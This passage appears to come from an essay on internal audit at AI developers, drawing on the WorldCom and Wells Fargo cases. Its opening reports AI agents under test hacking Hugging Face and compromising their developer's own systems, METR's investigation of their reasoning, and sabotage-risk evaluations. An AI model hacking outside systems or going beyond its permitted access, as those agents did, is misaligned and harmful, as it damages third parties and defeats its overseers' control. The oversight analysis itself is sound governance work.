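Outside reviewers continued to see confidential material in 2026. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) received the final version of the model, a "railfree" version, presumably without the usual safeguards, and the model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

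The most demanding case followed an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven agreed questions. They read, mostly with the help of AI, about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

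The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. At first OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a second set of 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, which overlapped with the first set. The investigators then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant message-board activity. Internal auditors will often have to work from a sample the audited team selected, and they could use a similar check.

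The amount of data also made the review harder. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although some of the agents involved in the attack ran on the same model. In its analysis, the model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. OpenAI raised the team's usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (fragments of words) a minute, and METR estimates that the analysis used about $400,000 in credits.

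The investigation left out much of what a board would want to know. OpenAI and the investigators agreed to exclude the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry and planned repairs. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, but agents continued to compromise its own systems after that. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives only this shorter period.

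OpenAI could also redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to thirty. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader wrote that no other industry would call such a report independent. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return for more data. The first reader has the better argument about control of the scope and the published text, but the return visits did make the findings more reliable.

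### What would differ for an internal team

An internal audit team would have some advantages over METR. It could give the board a full report without first clearing it for publication, and would not need to negotiate a list of questions with the executives. It could also follow the same control for months instead of six days. METR's evaluation of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, left out the general risk that a model might sabotage its developer, partly because a convincing assessment might require much deeper collaboration with the company. An internal team might be able to provide that depth.

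But working for the company does not guarantee access. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident could not query the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. The company had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. That may have been a sensible precaution, but internal auditors would also have been unable to query the model unless the board had arranged for someone to restore access.

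Executives may also be less open with a permanent team than they were with METR. They invited METR to look at particular subjects, usually for a limited time, and they knew that the public would hear about their cooperation. Internal auditors would come back every quarter and ask for things nobody had offered, such as the minutes of a tense board meeting or the list of people who can open the weights. The METR and Apollo cases are good evidence that reviewers can use secret material productively, but much weaker evidence that a company would let its own auditors choose which secrets to examine.

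### Who can refuse

The team that holds a record should not make the final decision on whether auditors see it. Suppose auditors ask for the logs of everyone who has opened the weights, and the head of security refuses, saying they would help a thief. The refusal may be justified, but the auditors are examining the work of the head of security, who could give the same reason to hide a failure.

The auditors can start by explaining what they need to learn from the logs and asking for the least risky way to see them. They might read the logs in a clean room, or choose thirty days at random and ask for only those days' logs. If the head of security still refuses, the dispute should go to senior management and then to the audit committee, like any other restriction on an audit. The committee can order the access, approve a narrower form of it, or knowingly accept limited assurance.

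If a law prevents auditors from following part of the Standards, the IIA requires them to disclose this and follow the rest. This rule could matter at a company whose safety tests involve classified information.

Delaying an auditor's request for access can have the same effect as refusing it. A company that releases a model every month could make its auditors wait for a quarterly board meeting and release two more models in the meantime. The audit charter could set a deadline, perhaps five working days, after which any unresolved request goes to the chair of the audit committee.

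Few directors can judge whether a log would help a thief, so they may need a security adviser who does not report to the head of security. Otherwise they would have to decide the dispute on the word of one of the parties.

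## Protecting reviewers from pressure by management

An executive can still persuade an auditor to leave something out of the report, even if the auditor has read every log. Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence an internal audit function that is formally independent. If this goes on for long enough, the auditors come to serve the people they review, which is known as capture. Even without an order, an auditor who owns shares in the company and hopes to join the research team may stop looking for faults that would delay a launch.

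### Eight kinds of pressure

The IIA's Standards contain a rule against each of the usual methods, but each rule leaves a gap:

| Pressure | Rule meant to stop it | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and shares | The board gives its views on the chief audit executive's pay (7.1) | Management can still decide the pay, and may include shares that lose value when a release slips |
| Promotion | Auditors tell the chief audit executive about conflicts of interest | Few people would declare that they hope for a job in research |
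| Budget cuts | The board approves the budget (6.3) and hears what a shortfall would mean (8.2) | Management can freeze hiring instead, or the board can accept the cut |
| Narrowed scope | The chief audit executive reports limits on scope to the board (9.4) | A charter can leave out model releases from the start |
| Softened wording | The chief audit executive reports pressure to change findings (7.1) | An auditor who agrees to the new wording may see nothing to report |
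| Delay | The chief audit executive can take the dispute to the board (8.1) | The company may release the model before the board meets |
| Isolation | The board meets the chief audit executive without managers present (6.3) | Executives choose whom they invite to their own meetings |
| Dismissal | The board authorises the removal (7.1) | An auditor who accepts a settlement has resigned |

IIA-Australia's factsheet *Chief Audit Executive Roadblocks* (2026) also describes cruder methods, such as managers refusing to meet the auditors, rewriting their reports, or filtering what they send to the audit committee.

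An executive can get round the rule on dismissal, even though it looks like the strongest of the eight. In her slides on political pressure on auditors, Patricia Miller, a former Deloitte partner who researched the subject, lists chief audit executives who lost their jobs in a restructuring or negotiated a package to leave. In such cases, the board may never vote on a removal. To address this, the chair of the audit committee could interview every departing chief audit executive alone, before the company offers a settlement.

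Softened wording is harder to prevent. Suppose auditors write that the company released a model after counting three crashed tests as failures, which kept the result below the threshold for stronger safeguards. The head of research suggests writing instead that "the treatment of anomalous runs could be clarified". Both sentences are accurate, and the auditors might accept the change to avoid conflict, but a director who reads the new sentence would not learn that anything had gone wrong. The audit committee could ask to see the first draft, with management's comments, beside the final report.

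Management can also isolate an auditor without any formal act. In one of Miller's examples, a chief audit executive took a problem to the board against an executive's wishes and then stopped being invited to key executive meetings. In another, an executive gave their own version of events to the chief executive and the board before the auditor could present the findings. In a third, the chief executive followed a lawyer's advice and refused to meet the auditor, to avoid learning about the problem. This treatment would seriously hinder an auditor at an AI developer, because a company that releases a model every month may make its important decisions in meetings arranged less than a week ahead.

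### What auditors say about pressure

The best-known figures come from *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015), by Miller and Larry Rittenberg, a professor emeritus at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. They surveyed about 500 chief audit executives in North America, ran focus groups, and interviewed 23 people at large companies and government bodies. Wisconsin School of Business' *Internal Auditors Face Intense Political Pressures to Influence Findings* (2015), a press release on the study, gives the main results:

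- Nearly 55% said that someone had directed them at least once to omit or modify an important finding.
- 49% said that someone had directed them not to audit a high-risk area.
- Nearly 32% said that someone had directed them to audit a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against another person.

The last figure shows that executives may want to use auditors as well as silence them. At an AI developer, for example, a product executive could ask for an audit of a safety team that keeps objecting to releases.

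The IIA asked a similar question in its 2015 global survey and got lower numbers. Among more than 10,000 internal auditors of all ranks, 23% said that someone had directed them to suppress or significantly modify a valid finding, and 11% preferred not to answer. The figure for chief audit executives was 29%, not much more than half of the 55% in the earlier study, though the IIA says its survey corroborates that study.

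Geography probably explains little of the difference, since 25% of North American auditors in the global survey said yes. The wording may explain more, because a chief audit executive who toned down one sentence after an argument could answer yes to "modify" and no to "significantly modify". The IIA also accepts that some of the pressure comes from honest disagreement about the facts. So the lower figure is the safer guide to serious interference, though it would still mean more than a quarter of chief audit executives had experienced it.

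The global survey is more useful on where the pressure comes from. Among chief audit executives who had felt it, 38% named the chief executive as a source and 24% the chief financial officer. Among junior auditors, 44% named their own audit department. The IIA offers some innocent explanations, such as inexperienced staff who raise trivial issues or write them up badly. But junior auditors would also report pressure from their own department if management had captured its head. If a chief audit executive gives way to the chief executive and tells staff to rewrite a finding, the board receives the rewritten version and hears no complaint.

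Few of these disputes concerned theft or fraud. Of 278 auditors who had felt pressure, at least 70% said the finding would have reflected badly on important operational managers. A finding that a safety classifier does not work would also reflect badly on such managers.

The IIA also asked what had happened to auditors, or members of their teams, who resisted pressure. A third reported exclusion from meetings and 18% reported lost opportunities, but only 4% reported budget cuts, 1% a demotion and 1% a pay cut. The IIA's rules therefore protect most against the retaliation that auditors report least. Auditors in teams of fewer than ten also reported pressure more often (27%) than those in teams of 50 to 299 (20%). A new audit function at an AI developer would almost certainly have fewer than ten auditors at first.

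Later surveys are less direct. *Internal auditors ‘bullied into silence’* (King, 2022) reports that 14% of the internal auditors who answered a survey at an IIA conference in Australia had been punished for an unfavourable report, in ways ranging from bullying by peers to dismissal. Conference attendees may not be typical of the profession.

The Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* surveyed 373 chief audit executives in late 2025 about budgets and staffing, but not about altered findings. The share reporting a budget cut in the past year rose from 11% to 19%, and the share calling their funding insufficient rose from 22% to 30%. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Audit report card*, 18% lost staff, close to the 19% recorded in 2009. Many companies were probably just saving money, so these figures are weak evidence of retaliation. They do show that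 cuts were common enough in 2025 that an executive could have cut the audit budget to weaken the auditors without it looking unusual.

In the same survey, 59% of chief audit executives who described their work as closely aligned with the company's strategy had sufficient funding, compared with 29% of those who called it only somewhat aligned. This result is harder to interpret than the previous one. Boards may well pay for audits that matter to the business, and the Internal Audit Foundation advises auditors to make the link to strategy visible. But if the strategy is to release models faster than competitors, an auditor who wants a bigger budget has a reason to avoid audits that slow releases.

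Surveys of this kind count orders and threats, so they miss auditors who have become loyal enough to management to do what it wants without being told. Such auditors might truthfully answer "never" to every question about pressure. Schuett cites several studies of this problem, including Roussy (2013) and Guénin-Paracini, Malsch and Tremblay (2015), when he calls independence a constant challenge for every internal audit function. Roussy interviewed internal auditors in Quebec's public sector and found that they behaved less like watchdogs than like helpers and protectors of the top manager.

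### How WorldCom's auditors reached the board

In 2002, internal auditors at WorldCom, an American telephone company, exposed one of the largest accounting frauds in history. Their work is the best-known case of internal audit succeeding against a senior executive.

WorldCom paid other companies to carry calls over their networks. It should have subtracted these payments, which it called "line costs", from its profits in the year it paid them. Instead, its finance staff moved some of them into accounts for long-term assets such as equipment. Because a company spreads the cost of an asset over many years, the transfers made current profits look much larger. According to WorldCom's own announcement, the transfers totaled $3.055 billion in 2001 and $797 million in the first quarter of 2002. Without them, the company would have reported losses for both periods.

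Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, moved a review of capital spending from the third quarter of 2002 up to May. Her team found questionable transfers, which she raised with Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, and David Myers, the controller. Sullivan asked her on 11 June to delay the review, according to a Fox News report based on the company's statement to the authorities, but she continued it.

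The next day Cooper and a colleague, Glyn Smith, contacted Max Bobbitt, the chair of the audit committee. WorldCom's revised statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, records that Bobbitt spoke to her again that day and met her on 13 June in Clinton, Mississippi. They agreed that the transfers needed further discussion with Sullivan and Myers, which gave the two executives a chance to explain before the board acted. On 25 June, thirteen days after the first call to Bobbitt, the board dismissed Sullivan and accepted Myers's resignation (PBS 2002).

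Cooper needed several of the protections that the IIA now recommends. She could change the timing of an audit, look at the accounts and call a director without anyone's permission. She also refused the chief financial officer's request for a little more time, which many people would have granted because it did not suggest a crime. In many companies, the chief financial officer has influence over the auditor's working life. The Internal Audit Foundation found that chief audit executives at publicly traded companies still mostly report to the chief financial officer for administrative matters.

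But WorldCom's safeguards had let false entries inflate its earnings for five quarters before the auditors found them. Richard Thornburgh (2003), the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, told a Senate committee that internal controls, corporate governance and individual responsibility had broken down broadly. The outcome depended heavily on Cooper's persistence, which a charter cannot guarantee.

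An auditor at an AI developer would usually have a harder case to make than Cooper did. She could show Bobbitt entries that broke an accounting rule, and he could use the rule to judge who was right. If an auditor complains that researchers read an ambiguous test result too generously, the head of research can give a plausible answer, and a part-time director may not know whom to believe.

### Whether the board can act

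Every rule in the table above depends on directors who are willing and able to overrule the chief executive, but some are unwilling. In the IIA's global survey, 12% of the chief audit executives who had felt pressure said it came from the board, and 6% named the audit committee. The survey report also cites cases from *The Politics of Internal Auditing* in which a committee did not want bad news, or was independent on paper but dominated by its chair or the chief executive. According to the Journal of Accountancy, some auditors also met resistance from company lawyers who wanted to protect an executive.

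OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, and they used it. But most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he soon returned. A board can lose a dispute like this because the company's value depends on people who can leave. An audit report documenting the directors' concerns might at least have given them something to show the staff and investors.

Most disputes between auditors and executives are minor, and the board might only need to order a repeat of a capability test or delay a release for a week. But executives accept such orders partly because the board could replace them. If everyone knows that it could not, executives can be slow and unhelpful without risking their jobs.

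Anthropic has tried to solve part of the problem by dividing power between two shareholders, as its October 2026 prospectus describes. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters, including the election of some directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees Anthropic describes as financially disinterested, holds another share that lets it elect and remove the majority of the board. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the founders' share lapses once fewer than three of them have remained in their company for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

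Suppose Anthropic's auditors report that a release broke the company's scaling policy, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagrees. The directors chosen by the trust could outvote him, and the founders could not use their 50.1% to remove those directors. An auditor would have better support at Anthropic than at a company where the founder elects the whole board.

Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, is both president of Anthropic and chair of its board. A chair normally has a large say in what the directors discuss, so an auditor who criticises management would need a way to reach the audit committee without going through her. The trust cannot step in. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, the prospectus gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy, and the trust acts mainly through its choice of directors.

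Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its four members in October were the head of a global health organisation, a national security specialist, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. People with that experience may be good at choosing directors who stand up to executives, but they are less likely to notice that those directors have misunderstood a technical audit.

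OpenAI's employees prevailed in 2023 by threatening to leave. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's employees could also join the founders in overruling the trust. Neither company's board can count on winning a serious dispute if the staff, many of whom own shares, side with the chief executive.

### Auditors who own shares

Owning shares in the company gives an auditor a conflict of interest even if nobody applies pressure. Suppose an auditor who earns $300,000 a year and owns $1 million of the shares finds a fault in a safety classifier, and repairing it would delay a launch by a month. If the delay lowered the share price by 5%, the auditor would lose $50,000, or two months' pay.

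An auditor who owns shares would also lose money in a disaster, but this makes reporting the fault the better financial choice only if a disaster is quite likely. If the fault has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that makes the shares worthless, the auditor's expected loss is $1,000 from staying silent and $50,000 from speaking up. The auditor would be better off reporting the fault only when the chance of ruin is above 5%, which is a reckless threshold for a catastrophe that might kill many people. The auditor can lose no more than the value of the shares, and the public would bear the rest of the harm.

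Most auditors would not make this calculation, and many would report the fault anyway. But the IIA lists bonuses and stock options that ignore long-term ethical behaviour among the risks to auditors' conduct. Owning shares may affect an auditor's judgement most when the evidence is unclear, because an auditor who wants a launch to go well may find the innocent explanation of a strange test result a little more convincing.

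Paying auditors in cash would remove this conflict only if those recruited from other teams also sold their existing shares, or worked only on audits that have little effect on the share price. Anthropic already requires its trustees to have no financial stake in the company, and it could apply the same rule to the auditors who inform the board.

Even if auditors were paid in cash, their colleagues would still hold shares. If an audit delays a launch, those colleagues may all be poorer, and they may know who wrote the report. Bank auditors face some of this pressure too, but few bank clerks have most of their savings tied to the bank's next product. Auditors could publish findings internally under the department's name, which would at least protect junior staff. The chief audit executive would remain an obvious target, and the board should expect to keep protecting that person after the dispute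 is settled.

### Internal audit as a contact for whistleblowers

Schuett proposes that employees who discover misconduct should be able to report it to internal audit. In his example, an engineer thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, but a research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer may not trust the legal or personnel department, because both answer to management. Internal auditors do not answer to management, and because they work for the company, the engineer can tell them about secret research without leaking it. They could take the matter to the board and advise the engineer on how to protect themselves.

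Receiving reports from staff would also help the auditors. Someone who works on a model every day may know about a problem that no planned audit would have found, and an executive can't easily filter a report from inside the research team. Schuett says that receiving such reports is not a typical role for internal audit, but it may be more common than he suggests. The Internal Audit Foundation found that most North American chief audit executives have duties beyond internal audit, and that whistleblower and ethics programmes are among the most frequent of these, after fraud investigation.

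The same survey report warns that extra duties may raise questions about independence and objectivity, and this one does. If auditors advise the engineer on how to respond to the research lead, they have taken a side, or will appear to have. They may then have to review the research lead's work a few months later. They would also be poorly placed to tell the board whether the whistleblowing system works, because they would be running it. The IIA's usual remedy for such conflicts is an outside firm that reports to the board.

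Auditors depend on staff to explain candidly how a process works, including the shortcuts. Staff may say less in interviews if they suspect that the auditor is also collecting evidence for a disciplinary case. A small team would also struggle with the workload, since one serious investigation could occupy an auditor for weeks and push a planned audit of the safeguards into the next year.

Confidentiality may be the hardest promise to keep. If only six engineers have seen a model's test results, and an auditor asks for those results the day after one of them complains, the research lead can guess who complained. To protect the engineer, the auditors could request the same records from several teams or wait for a scheduled audit, but waiting is dangerous when the model will be released in a week.

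Internal audit could still be one place to report a problem, as long as it is not the only one. The auditors could record the report and pass it to the chair of the audit committee within a day or two, while someone else investigates the accusation and advises the employee. An outside law firm that does no other work for the executives could do both, though it might need a technical expert to judge a claim about a model. Employees would also need a way to contact a board member directly, since some reports will be about the auditors. Their protection from dismissal depends partly on whistleblower law, whatever the company promises.

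## How the model has performed in banks and other companies

Banks and other large companies have employed internal auditors for decades, so there is some evidence about what they achieve. Most of it concerns whether companies with better auditors keep more reliable accounts. Nobody seems to have tested whether the three lines model as a whole prevents disasters. Individual failures are more revealing, and one of the best documented is the sales scandal at Wells Fargo, an American bank that had all three lines in place.

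### Better auditors and better accounts

Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues (2016), in *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality*, tested whether internal auditors' skill and independence matter separately or only in combination. They surveyed 189 chief internal auditors at Fortune 1000 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue, about the 2009 financial year. They measured skill by the average hourly cost of the audit staff, and independence partly by whether the audit committee or management had more influence over the auditors. They compared these scores with signs of unreliable accounts, such as abnormal accruals. Abnormal accruals are the part of reported profit that rests on accounting judgement instead of cash and that the company's ordinary business doesn't explain.

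Skill and independence were associated with better accounts only where auditors had both. This makes sense because an auditor has to find a problem and then report it. Suppose one team finds 80% of serious problems but, for fear of the chief executive, reports only a tenth of those. The board learns of 8% of the serious problems. If another team finds half the problems and reports half of those, the board learns of 25%, about three times as many. Averaging each team's two percentages would make the teams look almost equal, at 45% and 50%. Abbott and colleagues think this could explain why an earlier study, which added skill and independence into a single score, got mixed results.

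An AI developer could easily build an audit team that is competent but not independent by hiring excellent researchers as auditors and letting the head of research decide their budget. Checking the formal reporting line would not reveal the problem. In earlier research by three of the same authors, 96% of chief internal auditors agreed that they reported to the audit committee, so the answer hardly distinguished companies.

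The study found a correlation, but good auditing may not explain all of it. A well-run company may pay for good auditors and also keep honest accounts for other reasons.

Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues (2020) partly addressed this problem in *Are Internal Audits Associated with Reductions in Perceived Risk?* by comparing units within the same company. They matched audited business units with similar unaudited ones and asked the head of each how its risk and performance had changed. Heads of audited units reported a larger fall in risk and a larger improvement in performance. But these managers were rating their own units, and passing an audit may make a manager believe risk has fallen when it hasn't. Auditors also tend to pick units where risk is unusually high, and some of those would have improved without an audit.

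Carcello and colleagues found larger reductions in perceived risk where the audit function's quality was reviewed, internally or externally, and also where the function was used as a training ground for future managers. Abbott and colleagues had treated this use as a possible threat to independence, because auditors may want to please their future bosses. Carcello and colleagues' result on training may mean that ambitious people make good auditors, or that managers think well of audits by people who will soon be their colleagues.

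If quality reviews help, many companies are missing the benefit. In a 2015 survey for the IIA's *Internal Audit Quality Assurance and Improvement*, only 34% of chief audit executives said they fully met the profession's requirement for a quality programme. Many of the others had not told their audit committees that they fell short.

Schuett cites further studies that link internal audit with higher financial performance, better fraud prevention and stronger controls. Lin and colleagues (2011), for example, studied weaknesses in companies' controls. The number of weaknesses a company reports is hard to interpret, because good auditors prevent some and expose others, so better auditing could lower or raise it. Steinbart and colleagues (2012) found that internal audits of computer systems can improve information security. This may be the most relevant study on Schuett's list for AI developers,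 who have to protect their model weights in much the same way as other companies protect their data.

### Why catastrophes are harder to study

Accounting errors are fairly common, and detailed rules define them. A catastrophe from an AI model would be rare, so even a large benefit from auditing would be almost impossible to measure. Suppose internal audit halved a company's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, from 1% to 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need data from about 4,700 company-years with internal audit and 4,700 without. With ten developers in each group, collecting that data would take 470 years, and about 70 catastrophes would be expected in that time.

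Researchers could instead measure more common outcomes, such as how many misreported capability tests auditors find or how quickly teams repair faults. Those results would show whether auditors were doing useful work, but researchers would still have to infer whether that work led to fewer catastrophes.

### What the first two lines at Wells Fargo knew

Wells Fargo's retail unit, the Community Bank, had more than 6,000 branches and set its staff steep targets for selling accounts and cards. Thousands of employees cheated to meet them. They opened accounts that customers had not asked for, moved customers' money without permission and falsified personal details, according to the OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025). The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, was the bank's main regulator. Wells Fargo fired about 5,300 people for such misconduct between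 January 2011 and March 2016.

The first line knew the most about the sales problems at Wells Fargo. The bank's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by four of its directors, found that first-line leaders set targets they expected only half of the regions to meet. The share of new accounts that customers funded with more than a token sum fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. Regional managers complained, but Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the unit, and her senior colleagues mostly blamed dishonest individuals. The unit's own risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, reported to Tolstedt, and the bank counted her as first line. The directors found that she and Tolstedt kept the number of firings from the board.

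Michael Loughlin, the chief risk officer, led the second line. In 2012 he asked whether the sales targets were producing poor-quality sales and driving staff away, and the Community Bank gave a presentation he found unsatisfactory. When a regional leader raised her concerns with him, Tolstedt told the leader to stop talking to Loughlin. He could advise the business and warn the board, but he could not order Tolstedt to change anything. He had sales practices added to the board's list of notable risks in early 2014, after the *Los Angeles Times* had reported on them. In his review of his own work for 2013, he wrote that he "should have pushed harder".

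His department missed chances of its own. The chief operational risk officer knew that the Community Bank was firing about 1,000 people a year for sales misconduct, but thought this number was low for such a large unit. Nobody in the department was responsible for sales practices until 2015.

### What the auditors examined and reported

Internal audit at Wells Fargo looked independent on paper. Its head, David Julian, reported to the chair of the board's audit committee, and his department had about 1,100 people. The department had received a warning in 2004, eight years before Julian took over, when the bank's investigators wrote that employees felt they could not meet their targets without cheating. The investigators recommended reducing or dropping the targets and sent their report to the then chief auditor, among others. The directors found no evidence that anyone passed it further up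 the bank.

The auditors rated the Community Bank's systems for catching misconduct "Effective" in 2011 and again in December 2013 because the bank was finding, investigating and firing employees who cheated. They did not ask why so many were cheating. When they audited pay plans in 2012, they concluded from the documents that customer service and sales quality balanced the sales incentives, but did not interview bankers about how the plans worked in practice. They rated the unit's culture "Strong" in 2013 and 2014.

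Julian read the *Los Angeles Times* article in October 2013 and raised the issue at a management risk committee. The OCC accepted that his department had covered sales practices adequately that year. But from 2014 to 2016 the department did not complete a single audit of the controls over sales practices in the branches, where most of the problems were. The auditors planned one for 2015. In June of that year the OCC told the bank that its audit work on sales practices was too limited, but in October Paul McLinko, Julian's deputy for the Community Bank, approved removing sales practices from the audit.

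The audit committee did not hear about this change. Its papers for November 2015 and February 2016 still described an audit of account opening and sales practices. Julian said he learned of the change in March 2016, and the next report mentioned only account opening. The auditors had also concluded privately in October 2015 that the management of sales risks needed improvement, but they did not tell the board. When the scandal broke in September 2016, Julian wrote in an email that he wished he could say his department had tested for such activity, but he didn't think it had.

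McLinko had become close to the people he audited. He wrote that he wanted the Community Bank's leaders to "consider us more of a partner" than an auditor, and he promised Tolstedt and Russ Anderson that reports to the board's committees would contain no surprises. Russ Anderson edited a draft audit report, and some of her changes appeared in the final version. Reporting lines did not prevent any of this. McLinko's conduct resembles the quiet loyalty that surveys of pressure on auditors tend to miss.

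Both main accounts of the scandal come from interested parties. The directors published their report two weeks before a shareholders' meeting, and ISS, an influential adviser, recommended that shareholders vote against all four of them. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017) called the report only nominally independent. The OCC had its own reputation to defend, since it had supervised the bank throughout. Still, the two accounts agree that the main weakness was that the auditors checked how the bank caught cheats but not what was making people cheat.

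### The case against the chief auditor

The OCC brought charges against Julian and McLinko in January 2020 and asked for penalties of $2 million and $500,000. It later raised these to $7 million and $1.5 million. After a 38-day hearing, an administrative law judge, who hears cases inside the agency, recommended the larger sums in December 2022. He also recommended banning Julian from banking. In January 2025 the acting head of the OCC confirmed both penalties but rejected the ban.

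The decision found that both men had recklessly failed to plan proper audits and to warn their superiors. It also found that McLinko had lost his independence, and that Julian had kept quiet about bad news when the bank was setting executives' pay for 2016. Julian sat on the committee that recommended pay cuts for executives who had managed risk badly. He knew of three damaging findings about the Community Bank, including the OCC's criticisms, but there was no evidence that he raised them. The committee recommended cutting Russ Anderson's pay by $9,100, or 4%.

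Julian argued that the board already knew about the problem and that repeated warnings would have buried the important ones. The OCC answered that the misconduct had gone on for almost four years, so the warning needed repeating. He also argued that it was reasonable to monitor the business while the bank was changing its controls. The OCC replied that monitoring could not show whether controls worked, and that a bank could avoid testing forever if its controls kept changing. An AI developer's controls change all the time, so its auditors could give the same reason every year for not testing them.

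In American Banker's *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds off*, Julian accused the regulator of using him to distract from its own failures. He had some evidence. The OCC admitted in 2017 that it had not acted in time, and one of its examiners had written in May 2015 that management was the problem and audit was the wrong target.

Julian and McLinko appealed to the federal court of appeals in Washington, which never decided the case. OCC (2025) announced in April that Julian would pay $100,000 and McLinko $50,000, and that both would accept orders governing their future conduct. Neither admitted wrongdoing, according to Inman's *$18.5M in fines imposed on former Wells Fargo execs prove elusive* (2025). Julian's payment was 1.4% of the penalty the agency had imposed three months earlier. The OCC then settled with Russ Anderson, dropping her $10 million penalty and her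 ban from the industry, as American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* reports. Loughlin had paid $1.25 million and John Stumpf, the former chief executive, $17.5 million.

The small settlements leave it unclear whether the charge of recklessness would have survived in court. There is still evidence that the auditors left sales practices out of the one audit that would have tested them in the branches, and that the committee's papers were wrong. The case was a weak deterrent because it took more than five years, ended in a modest payment, and left the bank's insurance to pay the lawyers, though other chief auditors may still fear going through a case as long as Julian's.

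### Blurred responsibility and false security

The harshest official verdict on the model came from the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, set up after banks were caught manipulating interest rates. It concluded in 2013 that the three lines had given banks a misplaced sense of security. The commission thought the model blurred responsibility, and that risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the standing to challenge the people who made the money.

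Wells Fargo supports the point about responsibility, because everyone could say that dealing with the sales misconduct was someone else's job. The auditors thought the business should find the root cause of misconduct and the first two lines should check how pay plans worked in practice. The chief operational risk officer left sales practices to the business, the lawyers, human resources, audit and the investigators. Even within the audit department, McLinko's expert witness argued that some duties belonged to his superior, Julian, and others to the managers under him.

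ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, reasonably replies to this criticism that boards should design the lines as activities and then decide who can do each one objectively. A board following this advice would ask, for example, who finds out why people are cheating, and write down a name. An AI developer's board might ask who finds out why close test results keep being decided in the company's favour. This is better than filling in boxes on an organisation chart, though it is demanding for part-time directors.

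Simple arithmetic explains the false sense of security. If each of three lines misses 10% of serious problems, and they fail independently, all three miss only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%. If they all rely on a report that omits 5% of problems, all three miss about 5.1%, or roughly fifty times as many. Wells Fargo's chief risk officer depended on Russ Anderson for information about the Community Bank. For years the auditors also relied on the Community Bank's own quality team to inspect branches. They stopped in 2014, after finding that the team had not fixed faults the auditors had first reported in 2012. A third line can therefore discover that a shared source is unreliable, but in this case it was slow to do so.

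### Weak second lines and ritual audits

The commission's complaint that risk officers lacked standing applies to Loughlin, who could only try to persuade Tolstedt. Defenders of the model can fairly argue that the second line should be given more authority. Wells Fargo moved 4,100 risk staff from its business units to the central risk department in 2016 and planned to move another 1,100 in 2017. A frontier AI developer could do the same with far fewer people, but its risk officers would still have to challenge researchers whom the company badly needs to keep.

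In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued that auditors often check an organisation's system of controls instead of what the organisation actually does, and that their reports can reassure readers without giving them much knowledge. The culture ratings at Wells Fargo illustrate this. The auditors told the directors' lawyers that culture was "squishy" to test, but they rated it "Strong", partly because they had attended risk meetings and seen that risk managers were respected in the organisation.

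Some ritual in auditing is probably unavoidable, because nobody can audit everything directly. Auditors can limit it by regularly testing the underlying work. In a bank, that means calling customers to ask whether they wanted their new accounts, and in an AI company it might mean repeating a capability test instead of confirming that somebody signed the report.

Tim Leech and Lauren Hanlon (2016) propose replacing the three lines with five lines of assurance, which would give the chief executive and the board explicit responsibilities. Their criticism has force, since Stumpf championed the sales culture at Wells Fargo and the board did not insist on replacing Tolstedt when it lost confidence in her. But the IIA's present model already gives the board and senior management duties, and relabeling those duties would not have made the directors act sooner.

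Howard Davies, a former head of the UK's Financial Services Authority, and Maria Zhivitskaya examined these criticisms in 2018. They still called the model "the most carefully articulated risk management system that has so far been developed", in a passage that Schuett quotes. Their judgment compares the model with the alternatives and is little evidence of how well it works, but it does put the burden on critics to describe something better.

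### The dispute over the 2026 revision

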